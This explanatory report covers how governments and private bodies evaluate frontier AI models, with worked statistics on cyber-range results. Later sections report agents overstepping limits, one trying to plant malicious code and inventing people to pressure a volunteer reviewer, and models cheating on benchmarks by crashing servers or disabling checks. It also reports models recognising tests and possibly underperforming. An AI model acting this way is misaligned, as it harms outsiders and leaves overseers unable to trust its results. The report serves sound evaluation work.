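# Voluntary government evaluations of major AI risks and the case for private AI evaluators

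## Who evaluates advanced AI, and what an evaluation is

An evaluation of an AI system is a structured test or inquiry that produces evidence about what the system can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards stop it from doing. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, evaluate their own models before release. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also test these models. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman, head of the nonprofit Fathom, estimated that there are a few dozen private evaluators worldwide.

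The practical question behind this work is who can check a developer's claim that a new model is safe enough to release. Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, whose department houses CAISI, asked much the same question in May 2025: "Has someone checked out this model? Is this a safe model?" In the same remarks, reported in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, he added that "we're not going to regulate it". The American position has changed little since. In late September 2026, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House document promising to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The promise is voluntary, and NPR reported that no law yet requires third-party evaluation.

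### The risks that evaluators look for

Most of the testing concerns a short list of severe harms.

- **Cyberattack.** A model that can find flaws in software and write the code to exploit them could let unskilled people break into computer systems, or let skilled attackers work much faster.
- **Biological and chemical weapons.** A model could coach someone through the planning and troubleshooting that now require an expert, and so remove one of the barriers that keep most people from making such weapons.
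- **Loss of human control.** The people in charge of a very capable system might become unable to constrain it. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) lists the abilities that would matter: deceiving human operators, copying itself without help, and adapting to attempts to intervene.

Cyberattacks and weapons are mainly problems of misuse, where a person with bad intentions does harm with a model's help. Loss of control can happen without such a person, so evaluators have to study a model's tendencies as well as its abilities, because a model that can deceive its operators may never do so.

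### Capability evaluations, safeguard evaluations and audits

Suppose that a developer has finished training a model called Heron and wants to sell access to it next month.

A capability evaluation measures what Heron can do when testers try to get its best performance. For cyber risk, they might give it a set of software tools and a "capture the flag" task, in which it has to break into a practice computer and find a hidden piece of text. The task is scored automatically by whether Heron found the text. For biological risk, they might recruit people with no laboratory training, let half of them use Heron and the other half only a search engine, and compare how the two groups do on a harmless task that stands in for a dangerous one. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes both methods, along with large sets of expert-written questions and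 long sessions in which specialists probe a model by hand.

If Heron refuses to answer, the testers cannot learn what it knows, so they may have to get around its refusals before they can measure its capabilities. Even then, a low score is weak evidence that Heron lacks a capability, because the testers may have asked badly, given it the wrong tools, or stopped too early. The AI Security Institute concedes that it is still far from being able to claim that its tests draw out the most a determined attacker could get from a model. A capability evaluation can therefore provide stronger evidence of a danger than of its absence.

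A safeguard evaluation tests the version of Heron that customers would use, with its refusals and filters switched on, and measures how well those protections hold up. Testers rephrase forbidden requests, split them into innocent-looking pieces, or pretend to be vaccine researchers. They may also examine the protections one at a time. The UK government's founding paper included the security of model weights in this category. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who steals them can run Heron on their own computers without the developer's filters.

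An audit checks the company by comparing its claims, systems and practices with a stated standard, using information that the public cannot see. Suppose Heron's developer has promised to test every model for biological risk before release and to keep the weights where only a few employees can reach them. An auditor would ask for the test records and access logs and interview staff. She might discover that the biological tests ran on an earlier version of Heron, weeks before the last round of training, and that the list of people with access to the weights has tripled. Nobody could learn either fact by questioning the model. The weak point of an audit is the standard, because a company that has promised very little can pass easily.

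The findings on Heron may disagree, and a decision about release usually needs more than one of them. If Heron is excellent at breaking into networks but its safeguards withstand weeks of attack, the developer has an argument for releasing it. Weak safeguards matter less for biological risk if Heron provides no more biological knowledge than a textbook, though the next update could change that. An audit may also show that the developer is selling a different version from the one that passed every test.

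The AI Security Institute judges the science too young for independent evaluations to give confident assurance that a system is safe. One reason is that a test covers only the situations its designers thought of. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, told NPR that it is hard to make results informative outside the specific settings of the test. A newer reason is that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may behave better during the test, which especially weakens evidence about their tendencies. Mallen still thinks the findings can be useful evidence, and he cites fairly strong evidence that when current models cheat on a task, they are not doing so in pursuit of some long-term goal.

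### Testing by the developer, by a government and by a private third party

Who runs the tests affects both what they can find and how far outsiders can believe them.

Heron's developer knows the model best. Its engineers can test at any point in training, with every safeguard off and as much computing power as they choose to use. But they work for a company that wants to release Heron next month. In *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the British government said that developers should not be "marking their own homework". The institute's founding paper added that most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the leading companies, to no common standard, and that nobody outside could verify the results.

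A government evaluator does not profit from Heron's sales, and it can use classified information. To judge whether an answer about a nerve agent would really help an attacker, a tester may need knowledge that only weapons scientists with security clearance have. The UK government claimed that only governments can run evaluations on national security questions. That is too strong if it covers whole subjects such as biology, since SecureBio, a private nonprofit, tested the biological capabilities of OpenAI's Astra model before its release. The claim is more plausible for the part of the work that depends on classified knowledge.

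In the narrow sense, a third-party evaluator is a private body that neither develops nor buys the model. UK AISI uses the term more broadly to include government bodies such as itself. A private evaluator works with the access the developer grants, under terms the two negotiate. It can bring specialised knowledge and ideas for tests that the developer's staff did not have. University researchers and civil society groups can play the same role.

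Evaluations also differ in timing. A pre-deployment evaluation happens before the public can use the model, while it is still easy to fix the model or delay its release. Later tests are still necessary because a model can gain abilities after release, for instance when its developer connects it to web search or when outsiders find a better way to prompt it. Outside evaluators, public or private, can run these later tests on any model that is on sale, but they need the developer's cooperation to test a model before release.

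### How the government institutes began and changed

Both institutes date from early November 2023, when Britain hosted an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The British one grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a team the government had assembled over the previous four months, and opened as the AI Safety Institute on 2 November. Its remit covered misuse, the security of AI systems, loss of control, and social harms such as bias and misinformation. According to its founding paper, the institute is not a regulator, will not designate any system as safe, and bears no responsibility for decisions about release.

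The United States announced its counterpart during the same summit. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), the new body would sit within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement science. It would help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of AI models, write standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and provide environments where researchers could study "emerging AI risks" and known impacts. President Biden had signed the underlying executive order earlier that week.

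In its first months, the US institute had no formal arrangement for seeing models before their public release. Then, on 29 August 2024, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each gave the institute a framework for access to the company's major new models before and after release. The institute planned to work with its British partner to suggest safety improvements to the companies. Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the memoranda are not legally binding. CAISI announced further agreements of this kind in 2026.

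In 2025 both governments dropped "safety" from the names of their AI institutes, beginning with Britain. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced on 14 February that the body was now the AI Security Institute, that it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, and that it "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The institute also gained a team on criminal misuse, including fraud and child sexual abuse images. Loss of control remained a concern. Ten days later Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, told Parliament that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from the people who misuse them (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

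The American change was more openly political. In its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the U.S. Department of Commerce turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI on 3 June 2025. Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had passed under the guise of national security for far too long. The department also narrowed the institute's mandate. It replaced the standards for authenticating AI content and the general language about trust with a focus on national security, and added a task that the 2023 announcement had not mentioned, which was to assess foreign AI systems and any hidden backdoors in them.

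A month later the Trump Administration (2025) published America's AI Action Plan, a list of policy recommendations with a short passage headed "Build an AI Evaluations Ecosystem". The passage mostly proposes work for federal agencies and researchers: guidelines for agencies to evaluate the AI systems they use, funding for the science of measurement, secure sites for trying out new systems, and meetings at least twice a year under CAISI's auspices. It also suggests that regulators explore, over time, using evaluations to apply existing law. It does not mention private auditors. A separate part of the plan, on severe risks, recommends that CAISI lead evaluations of frontier systems "in partnership with frontier AI developers". NIST added to the ecosystem in May 2026 when it renamed and expanded a consortium of outside organisations that works on AI measurement, as ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames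 Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026) reported.

In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The order changed CAISI's name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, though the older abbreviation is more familiar. The new name can mislead because researchers normally use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical system that outdoes people at every kind of thinking, while the centre tests the same commercial models as before.

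The centre's duties barely changed. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the June 2025 text almost word for word, replacing "AI" with "SI". The centre will ask companies that build or test AI to sign agreements with it, which they are free to refuse. It will also take charge of the government's unclassified testing for abilities that could threaten the country's security, and will concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

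That list omits loss of control, although the words "such as" leave it open, and "demonstrable" risks could include loss of control once someone has demonstrated it. The centre has begun to publish on a related subject, with a NIST news item announcing key practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of models. But unlike the British institute's founding paper, the American mandate does not name loss of control as a priority. The mandate also requires the centre to oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and to secure US dominance of international standards. These aims are ordinary for a commerce department, but they are in tension with the job of reporting bad news about American models.

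### Who tests, who pays, and what follows from a bad result

Any system for checking advanced AI has to settle these three matters, and an answer to one does not supply the others.

The current American debate is about whether advanced AI should be tested by the government or by private bodies that the government would recognise. *Check Before Launch*, a memo from the think tank Third Way that argues for mandatory vetting, presents two main options. CAISI could examine each model itself, or independent verification organizations (IVOs) could do so. IVOs are private auditors that feature in draft bills from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan.

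Taxpayers, donors, or developers can fund evaluations. Developers can best afford to, but a developer that hires its own evaluator can replace that evaluator next time. A common fund that every developer pays into would make evaluators less dependent on the developers they evaluate, though somebody would have to run the fund and choose the evaluators.

Today, the developer mostly decides what happens after a bad result. It may add safeguards, disclose the problem, postpone the release, or go ahead. Under the CAISI route in the Third Way memo, the centre would hold back models whose risks it found unacceptable. This requires limits set in advance, because otherwise the centre would have to negotiate over every disappointing score with a company that has a launch date. The AI Security Institute has started to work on such limits, which it calls capability thresholds, and aims to define beforehand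 which test results would count as crossing one.

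## How a government evaluation is carried out

Heron's developer plans to start selling the model next month, and CAISI wants to test it first. No law obliges the developer to cooperate, so the process starts with an agreement. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk reported that CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

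NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* outlines the terms of CAISI's agreements with AI companies. CAISI can evaluate a company's models before public release, assess them again afterward, and do other research with the company. The two sides share information, which the government hopes will lead to voluntary product improvements and a clearer view of how American AI compares with foreign AI. The agreements allow testing in classified environments and leave room to adapt as the technology changes.

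By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased. NIST gave the count without listing the models or results, so readers can learn little from it about what CAISI found. The detailed public evidence comes mainly from UK AISI and from CAISI's reports on Chinese models, which CAISI can test without an agreement because their developers have put the weights online.

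### Getting hold of the model

If Heron's developer signs, it can let CAISI use Heron through a cloud service without handing over the weights. CAISI used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models this way for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which compared them with a Chinese model.

The harder choice is which version of Heron to provide. Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests and add separate filters, called classifiers, that detect and block such requests. NIST reports that developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. Reduced safeguards can still be substantial. In the GLM-5.2 comparison, CAISI measured the American models' capabilities with the filters off but the trained refusals still active. A model that refuses part of a task will score below its real ability.

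The AI Security Institute considers fuller access essential. It wants a "helpful only" version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse requests, as well as the version customers will use. It also wants to switch the filters on and off, and to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the kind of task being tested. It wants to talk regularly with the company's testers, who know how to get the best performance from the model and have their own results for comparison.

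A leak about an unreleased model could harm its developer, so the institute gives each major company and each pre-release exercise a code name, and gives access only to named staff. The institute also needs to protect its test questions, because a later model could learn the answers during training. One protection is a guarantee that the developer will not log the tests.

### Choosing the tests and getting a full performance

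Evaluators have little time when a model is due to launch in a month. In 2024 the AI Security Institute was piloting a three-tier scheme. The first tier, automated testing, takes a few days, or up to two weeks including quality checks and a report. If the tests reveal a worrying jump in ability, testers spend another week or two working partly by hand to find new ways to draw the ability out. If they find something serious, experts probe the model for several weeks, perhaps with an experiment involving human volunteers. The scheme relies on the automated tests to identify models that need closer study, and the institute considers it an open scientific question how often they miss such models.

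To save time, the institute designs its experiments and drafts its report before the model arrives. This practice, called preregistration, also makes it harder for testers to switch later to whichever analysis produces the most striking result, because they have already written down their methods and scoring rules.

CAISI runs several kinds of tests, according to slides NIST (2026) prepared in March. Automated tests cover software engineering, general reasoning and mathematics. CAISI works with other agencies to test for dangerous cyber, chemical and biological abilities. It also tests how well AI agents resist attack. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. An attacker may try to hijack it with instructions hidden in an email or document.

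Heron's first score will probably understate what it can do, so testers reword the instructions, adjust the settings, and build software around the model (scaffolding) that lets it manage files or search the internet. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a short formatting instruction supplied by its developer, Z.ai. If testers refine their prompts on the questions used in the final test, the score will be too high, so the AI Security Institute keeps separate questions for practice.

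Some tasks are easy to score because the agent either finds the hidden text or does not. An essay answer about chemistry is harder to score, so the institute has another AI model grade it against an expert's list of points, and calibrates that grader against human experts' scores.

### Classified knowledge and the TRAINS Taskforce

CAISI convenes the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, a group of experts from several federal agencies, to help with national security questions, where a tester may need classified knowledge. NIST says that evaluators from across government may take part in CAISI's tests and that they regularly give feedback through the taskforce.

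CAISI must coordinate with other agencies, including the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the intelligence community, according to NIST. CAISI's own mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations, but the new agreements support testing in classified environments, where a weapons scientist could compare Heron's advice with facts that no public test can contain. Because such testing is secret, outside researchers cannot check the result, and a developer may learn of a problem without learning exactly why it is one. The AI Security Institute is still working out how to disclose findings that involve national security to developers.

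### The report, the repair and the retest

The AI Security Institute wants enough time to test, check its results and report them before the launch. It has to tell the company enough to fix any problems it finds without revealing its whole testing method.

OpenAI reported in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) that CAISI had tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer on a person's behalf, and found two new security flaws. In some circumstances, the flaws could have let a sophisticated attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites. CAISI's demonstration attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

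A flaw of this kind is easy to act on because the repair is quick and the developer gains nothing by leaving it in place. If CAISI instead found that Heron was dangerously good at virology, the developer might need months to work on safeguards and would have much more to lose by acting.

Every change to the model can also make earlier results out of date. This can happen quickly. For example, UK AISI tested two versions of the same Anthropic model within about a month.

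### A simulated attack on a company network

In April 2026, UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on 7 April. AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model succeeded 73% of the time on short, expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

Real attacks involve long chains of such tasks, so UK AISI also built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for an agent to attack. One range, called The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to complete takeover, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. No earlier model had finished it. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

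The range is easier to attack than a well-run company's network because it has no defenders or defensive software, and the agent is not penalized for setting off alarms. UK AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended systems on its own once someone has given it access to the network. It remains unknown whether the model could defeat a well-defended system.

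In May, UK AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10, up from the 2 of 10 reported earlier in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

Going from 3 successes to 6 looks like a doubling, but ten attempts are very few. A model with a fixed success rate will do better in some sets of ten than in others, just as a fair coin will sometimes land heads seven times in ten. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty. It gives the range of underlying success rates that are reasonably compatible with the observed count. If p is the observed proportion, n is the number of attempts, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval, then:

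centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

For 3 successes in 10, the centre is about 0.36 and the half-width about 0.25, so the interval runs from 11% to 60%. The same calculation gives the following intervals for the other results.

| Model | Finished The Last Ones | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0–28% |
| GPT-5.5, May result | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
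| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |

The intervals for the two versions of Mythos Preview overlap heavily, but overlap does not settle whether their success rates differ. One version succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and the other in 6 of 10. If both were equally good, chance would split the nine successes at least this unevenly about 37% of the time, so these results alone do not establish an improvement. If each version had made 40 attempts and succeeded at the same rates, 12 times and 24 times, chance would produce a gap this large only 1–2% of the time. But extra attempts cost money, because each can use up to 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes.

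The newer version also finished UK AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, while the April version had not completed it. Counting completed steps also helps compare the two versions, because the table counts an attempt as a failure whether it stops at step 5 or step 30. Together, this evidence makes an improvement likely.

### Why a failure is weak evidence

A failed test can reveal little about the ability it was designed to measure. The Cooling Tower range tests attacks on operational technology, the equipment that runs industrial plants. When the April version of Mythos Preview failed, AISI noted that it had got stuck in the sections involving ordinary office computers. The failure therefore provided almost no evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

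An agent sometimes fails a task because it runs out of tokens. UK AISI limits each of its shorter cyber tasks to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare new models with old ones. Within that limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time. When UK AISI removed the limit, GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth on every attempt. An evaluator who had stopped at 2.5 million tokens could have reported that the model lacked an ability it would show to an attacker who allowed it more tokens.

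Failure is also statistically weak evidence. Opus 4.6 failed to finish The Last Ones ten times in a row, which is compatible with a success rate as high as 28%. A model that succeeds one time in ten has about a 35% chance of failing all ten attempts in an evaluation. An attacker who makes 50 independent attempts with the same model has a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

A test can also become too easy to be informative. UK AISI summarises results on its shorter tasks with a "time horizon", which is how long a human expert would need for the tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, faster than its November estimate of eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the trend by a wide margin, but AISI could not determine how wide because Mythos Preview solved all six of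 the longest tasks every time, even with the token limit, and the suite contains nothing harder.

The general direction is still clear, because METR, a nonprofit that measures time horizons for software work, has results that imply a similar doubling time. The exact pace is much less certain, because UK AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. The longest tasks have the fewest human timings.

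### When the agents had real internet access

On the morning of 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security staff noticed data leaving one of its test systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The institute was comparing an existing cyber range with a new one, using seven models in 122 runs. It had given the agents access to the live internet so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. It stopped the runs within an hour. AISI published its *Incident Report* on 4 August, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

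In 10 of the 122 runs, UK AISI identified a total of 19 actions in which an agent went beyond the test and acted against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the volunteer reviewer, who refused. UK AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, though it concedes that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on alert humans.

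Going by the counts, Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs, or about 21%. But the runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on a public website, and later agents found and used them. It would therefore be a mistake to treat 21% as a general rate or to calculate a Wilson interval, which assumes independent attempts. UK AISI traces most of the 19 actions to one sustained effort by a single agent.

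The test itself was also faulty. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going out of bounds. Nobody had told it to leave outsiders alone. The programmer Simon Willison was surprised that UK AISI had given agents internet access with their cyber classifiers off, and found it "entirely unsurprising" that they then attacked real targets. The set-up did make the attacks possible, but it does not fully explain them, since some agents went out of bounds even with correct instructions, and five of the seven models never did so in 44 runs.

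UK AISI is tightening internet access, adding monitoring that can stop a run in progress, and checking that each task has a legitimate solution. It is also searching its past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed. METR is due to review the incident independently, and Anthropic plans to assess the transcripts of its own model.

In September UK AISI studied the same kind of behaviour in simulation, where an agent could not reach any real volunteers. It tested whether GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship, would carry out supply-chain attacks, which corrupt software that other people rely on. It reported that Astra carried out such attacks without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

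Astra did better in another simulation. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour across 54,218 tasks, while GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. The two results are compatible because a model can behave better than its predecessor in most situations and worse in one particular kind. Evaluators therefore need to be careful when they generalise about a model's tendencies from a single test environment.

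### Measuring Chinese models

CAISI's reports on Chinese models mostly compare them with other models. In April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its weights. DeepSeek's own results put the model about level with American models released two months earlier. CAISI judged it to be about eight months behind the frontier, level with GPT-5.

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90%, one point below Claude Opus 4.6. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. A model's training data may include public questions and their answers, and a developer can report only the tests on which its model does well. CAISI committed to its nine tests beforehand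 so that it could not pick them based on the results. But outsiders cannot inspect PortBench, so they have to trust that it is fair. This matters more when the evaluator also has a mandate to promote American technology.

CAISI combines nine scores into one by adapting item response theory, a method from educational testing. The method treats each model as a student with an ability, θ, and each task as an exam question with a difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)), which is 50% when ability equals difficulty and rises as ability exceeds it. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the observed results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of success. Opus 4.6 scored 999 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed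 about three times in four. The method assumes that one number can describe a model's ability across all subjects, which makes models easy to rank but hides differences between their abilities in subjects such as chemistry and hacking.

In July CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June, was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Overall it matched GPT-5.2, which was six months older. On PortBench it scored 41.7% (standard error 4.5 points), and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 43.8% (standard error 5.4 points). The gap is much smaller than the uncertainty, so these scores don't show which model is better.

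CAISI also tested GLM-5.2's safeguards. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests. But when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software, without the malicious framing, it refused none. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. Even perfect results on these tests would have offered limited reassurance, because anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can remove its refusals.

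UK AISI has measured the gap separately for cyber abilities. It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. This gap gives a government a rough estimate of how long it has to prepare before a dangerous ability it finds in a closed American model becomes available to everyone.

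### When a model cheats or recognises the test

All of these scores are valid only if the model did the task the testers had in mind. CAISI searched its old transcripts for cases where a model had done something else. In the resulting post, Hamin and Edelman define cheating as solving a task by exploiting a gap between what the test is meant to measure and how the testers built it. For example, a model may find the answer on the internet or satisfy the automatic scorer without doing the work.

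Most of the cheating rates were low. On Cybench, a public set of cyber tasks, the model succeeded by cheating in at least 0.3% of the logs. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, it succeeded by looking up newer versions of the code in at least 0.1% of the logs and by disabling checks in at least 0.2%. The rate was higher on CAISI's internal CVE-Bench, where the task was to exploit a known flaw in a server. In at least 4.8% of those logs, the model succeeded by crashing the server instead. These figures are lower bounds because CAISI can count only the cheating it detected.

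The problem has probably grown since then. In July 2026, UK AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic had earlier built impossible versions of common tests, which a model could pass only by cheating. NIST notes that some leading models cheated in most cases. More capable models generally cheated more.

Cheating makes a score hard to interpret, whether evaluators count the run as a success or a failure. Heron may have found the answer online because it could not break into the practice computer, or because looking it up was quicker. In the second case, marking the run as a failure would understate a real danger. Cheating also distorts comparisons between models, because it penalises those that stick to the intent of the instructions. Hamin and Edelman focus on whether the test still measures what it should, not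 on whether the model knew it was breaking the rules. They recommend clearer rules, fewer loopholes, and a review of the transcripts. Since agents produce far more text than people can read, CAISI suggests using AI tools to search it.

A model that recognises a test may change its behaviour without breaking any rule. In April 2026 UK AISI reported that an agent in one of its isolated test environments had identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. If Heron can work out that it is in a government test, it could in principle underperform on dangerous tasks or follow instructions more carefully than usual.

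OpenAI raised this difficulty when it revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), an account of the model's testing, six days after release. It added that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings, and that readers should consider the evidence that the model recognises tests. The revision also discusses cases in which the model reasons, in its written working, about how it will be graded.

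Bad behaviour is also ambiguous. UK AISI cannot yet be certain when the Mythos 5 agent understood that the people it was deceiving were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional scenario. If it thought the scenario was fictional, the incident is weaker evidence about what it would do when it knew the stakes were real, though the volunteer reviewing its code would have been in the same danger.

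## What it means that government testing is voluntary

Heron's developer can refuse CAISI at every stage. It can decline to sign an agreement. If it signs, it can still hold back a particular model, offer only a version that still refuses harmful requests, or withdraw from the agreement. CAISI cannot fine the developer or demand its records. If CAISI finds that Heron can break into hospital networks, it can tell the developer, alert other agencies and suggest fixes, but it cannot order the developer to delay the release.

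Other parts of the government have more power than CAISI. The Commerce Department controls exports of sensitive technology, and in June 2026 the government used an export control directive to shut off an Anthropic model that the public was already using. Signing an agreement with CAISI is legally voluntary, but companies that sign know the government has these other powers.

CAISI also decides how much to publish, and lately it has published less. In November the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reported that the centre had stopped releasing its research. Members of Congress had been asking since August why its reports on the safety of particular systems no longer appeared. The centre still issues guidance. On 16 October it joined the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in publishing practices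 for handling AI incidents, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. Those practices may help a company contain a runaway agent, but a buyer cannot use them to compare models.

Some American states require more openness. Tam's *United States*, a November 2026 survey of frontier AI law, lists a California law that makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, a New York law that takes effect in January 2027, and annual independent audits in Illinois from 2028. None of the duties it lists requires a developer to give a government its model for testing.

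### Why companies take part

One reason developers volunteer is to get access to the government's classified expertise, which they cannot hire. Free testing by skilled outsiders is useful even when it doesn't draw on classified knowledge, as OpenAI learned when CAISI found the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent.

Taking part also helps a company's reputation, and announcing it can bring some credibility even if the company publishes no results. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted its Astra model for federal review and called the process "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. He added that working closely with the institutes in the United States, Britain and elsewhere would matter more as models improved.

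The government is also a large customer, so developers that hope to sell to federal agencies have a reason to stay on good terms with them, though the evidence that contracts motivate developers is indirect. Anthropic's relationship with the Department of War had already broken down when the government shut off the company's model, and Third Way asks whether the administration was predisposed to punish Anthropic.

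Finally, cooperation may prevent compulsory rules. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kicking the Tires* (2026), a commentary from a Washington think tank, argued in May that a voluntary testing period would spare developers a public backlash for knowingly releasing models that threaten critical systems, and might head off more onerous requirements. The signatories of the White House Accord may have the same motive. They agreed in December to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). But a company that cooperates to prevent a law has less reason to continue once the law looks unlikely.

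All these motives are strongest for a large, well-known company with federal customers. A small developer that puts its model weights online and moves on to the next model has less reason to cooperate.

### When silence counts as bad news

In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of an economic argument that voluntary disclosure should spread until nearly everyone takes part. The argument starts with the idea that buyers become suspicious when a seller could easily prove that a product is good but chooses not to.

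Suppose five developers have models with safety scores of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 out of 100. Each developer knows its own score and can publish a trustworthy test result at no cost, but cannot fake one. Buyers know the five scores but not which model has which, and they pay more for a model they believe is safer. If nobody publishes, buyers assume every model scores 50, the average. The developers at 90 and 70 are then losing money by staying silent, so they publish. Buyers can work out that the remaining three average 30, so the developer at 50 has a reason to publish too.

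| Scores of the silent developers | Score buyers assume | Who gains by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 90, 70, 50, 30, 10 | 50 | 90 and 70 |
| 50, 30, 10 | 30 | 50 |
| 30, 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 10 | 10 | Nobody |

The last developer can stay silent, but buyers now know its score anyway. No law was necessary.

The result depends on the assumptions, starting with how much a developer loses by being tested. Suppose each loses the equivalent of 15 points through delay and the risk of leaks. The developer at 30 would then be left with 15 points by publishing, but would get 20 by staying silent next to the developer at 10. So the two developers that buyers most need to know about both stay silent.

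The process cannot start if results are secret. The developer at 90 cannot prove its score, so buyers keep assuming 50 for everyone and the developer earns nothing from its extra safety. Letting companies announce that they took part, but not how they did, helps little because all five can announce it, including the one at 10.

The argument also fails when buyers cannot tell who was tested. Suppose there are ten developers, two at each score, and the government has tested one of each pair without naming them. The five untested developers have nothing to publish, and their average score is 50. If the tested developers at 30 and 10 also stay silent, the silent group has seven members with an average of about 41 (290 divided by 7). Staying silent gains the tested developer at 30 about 11 points and the one at 10 about 31, so neither is forced to publish.

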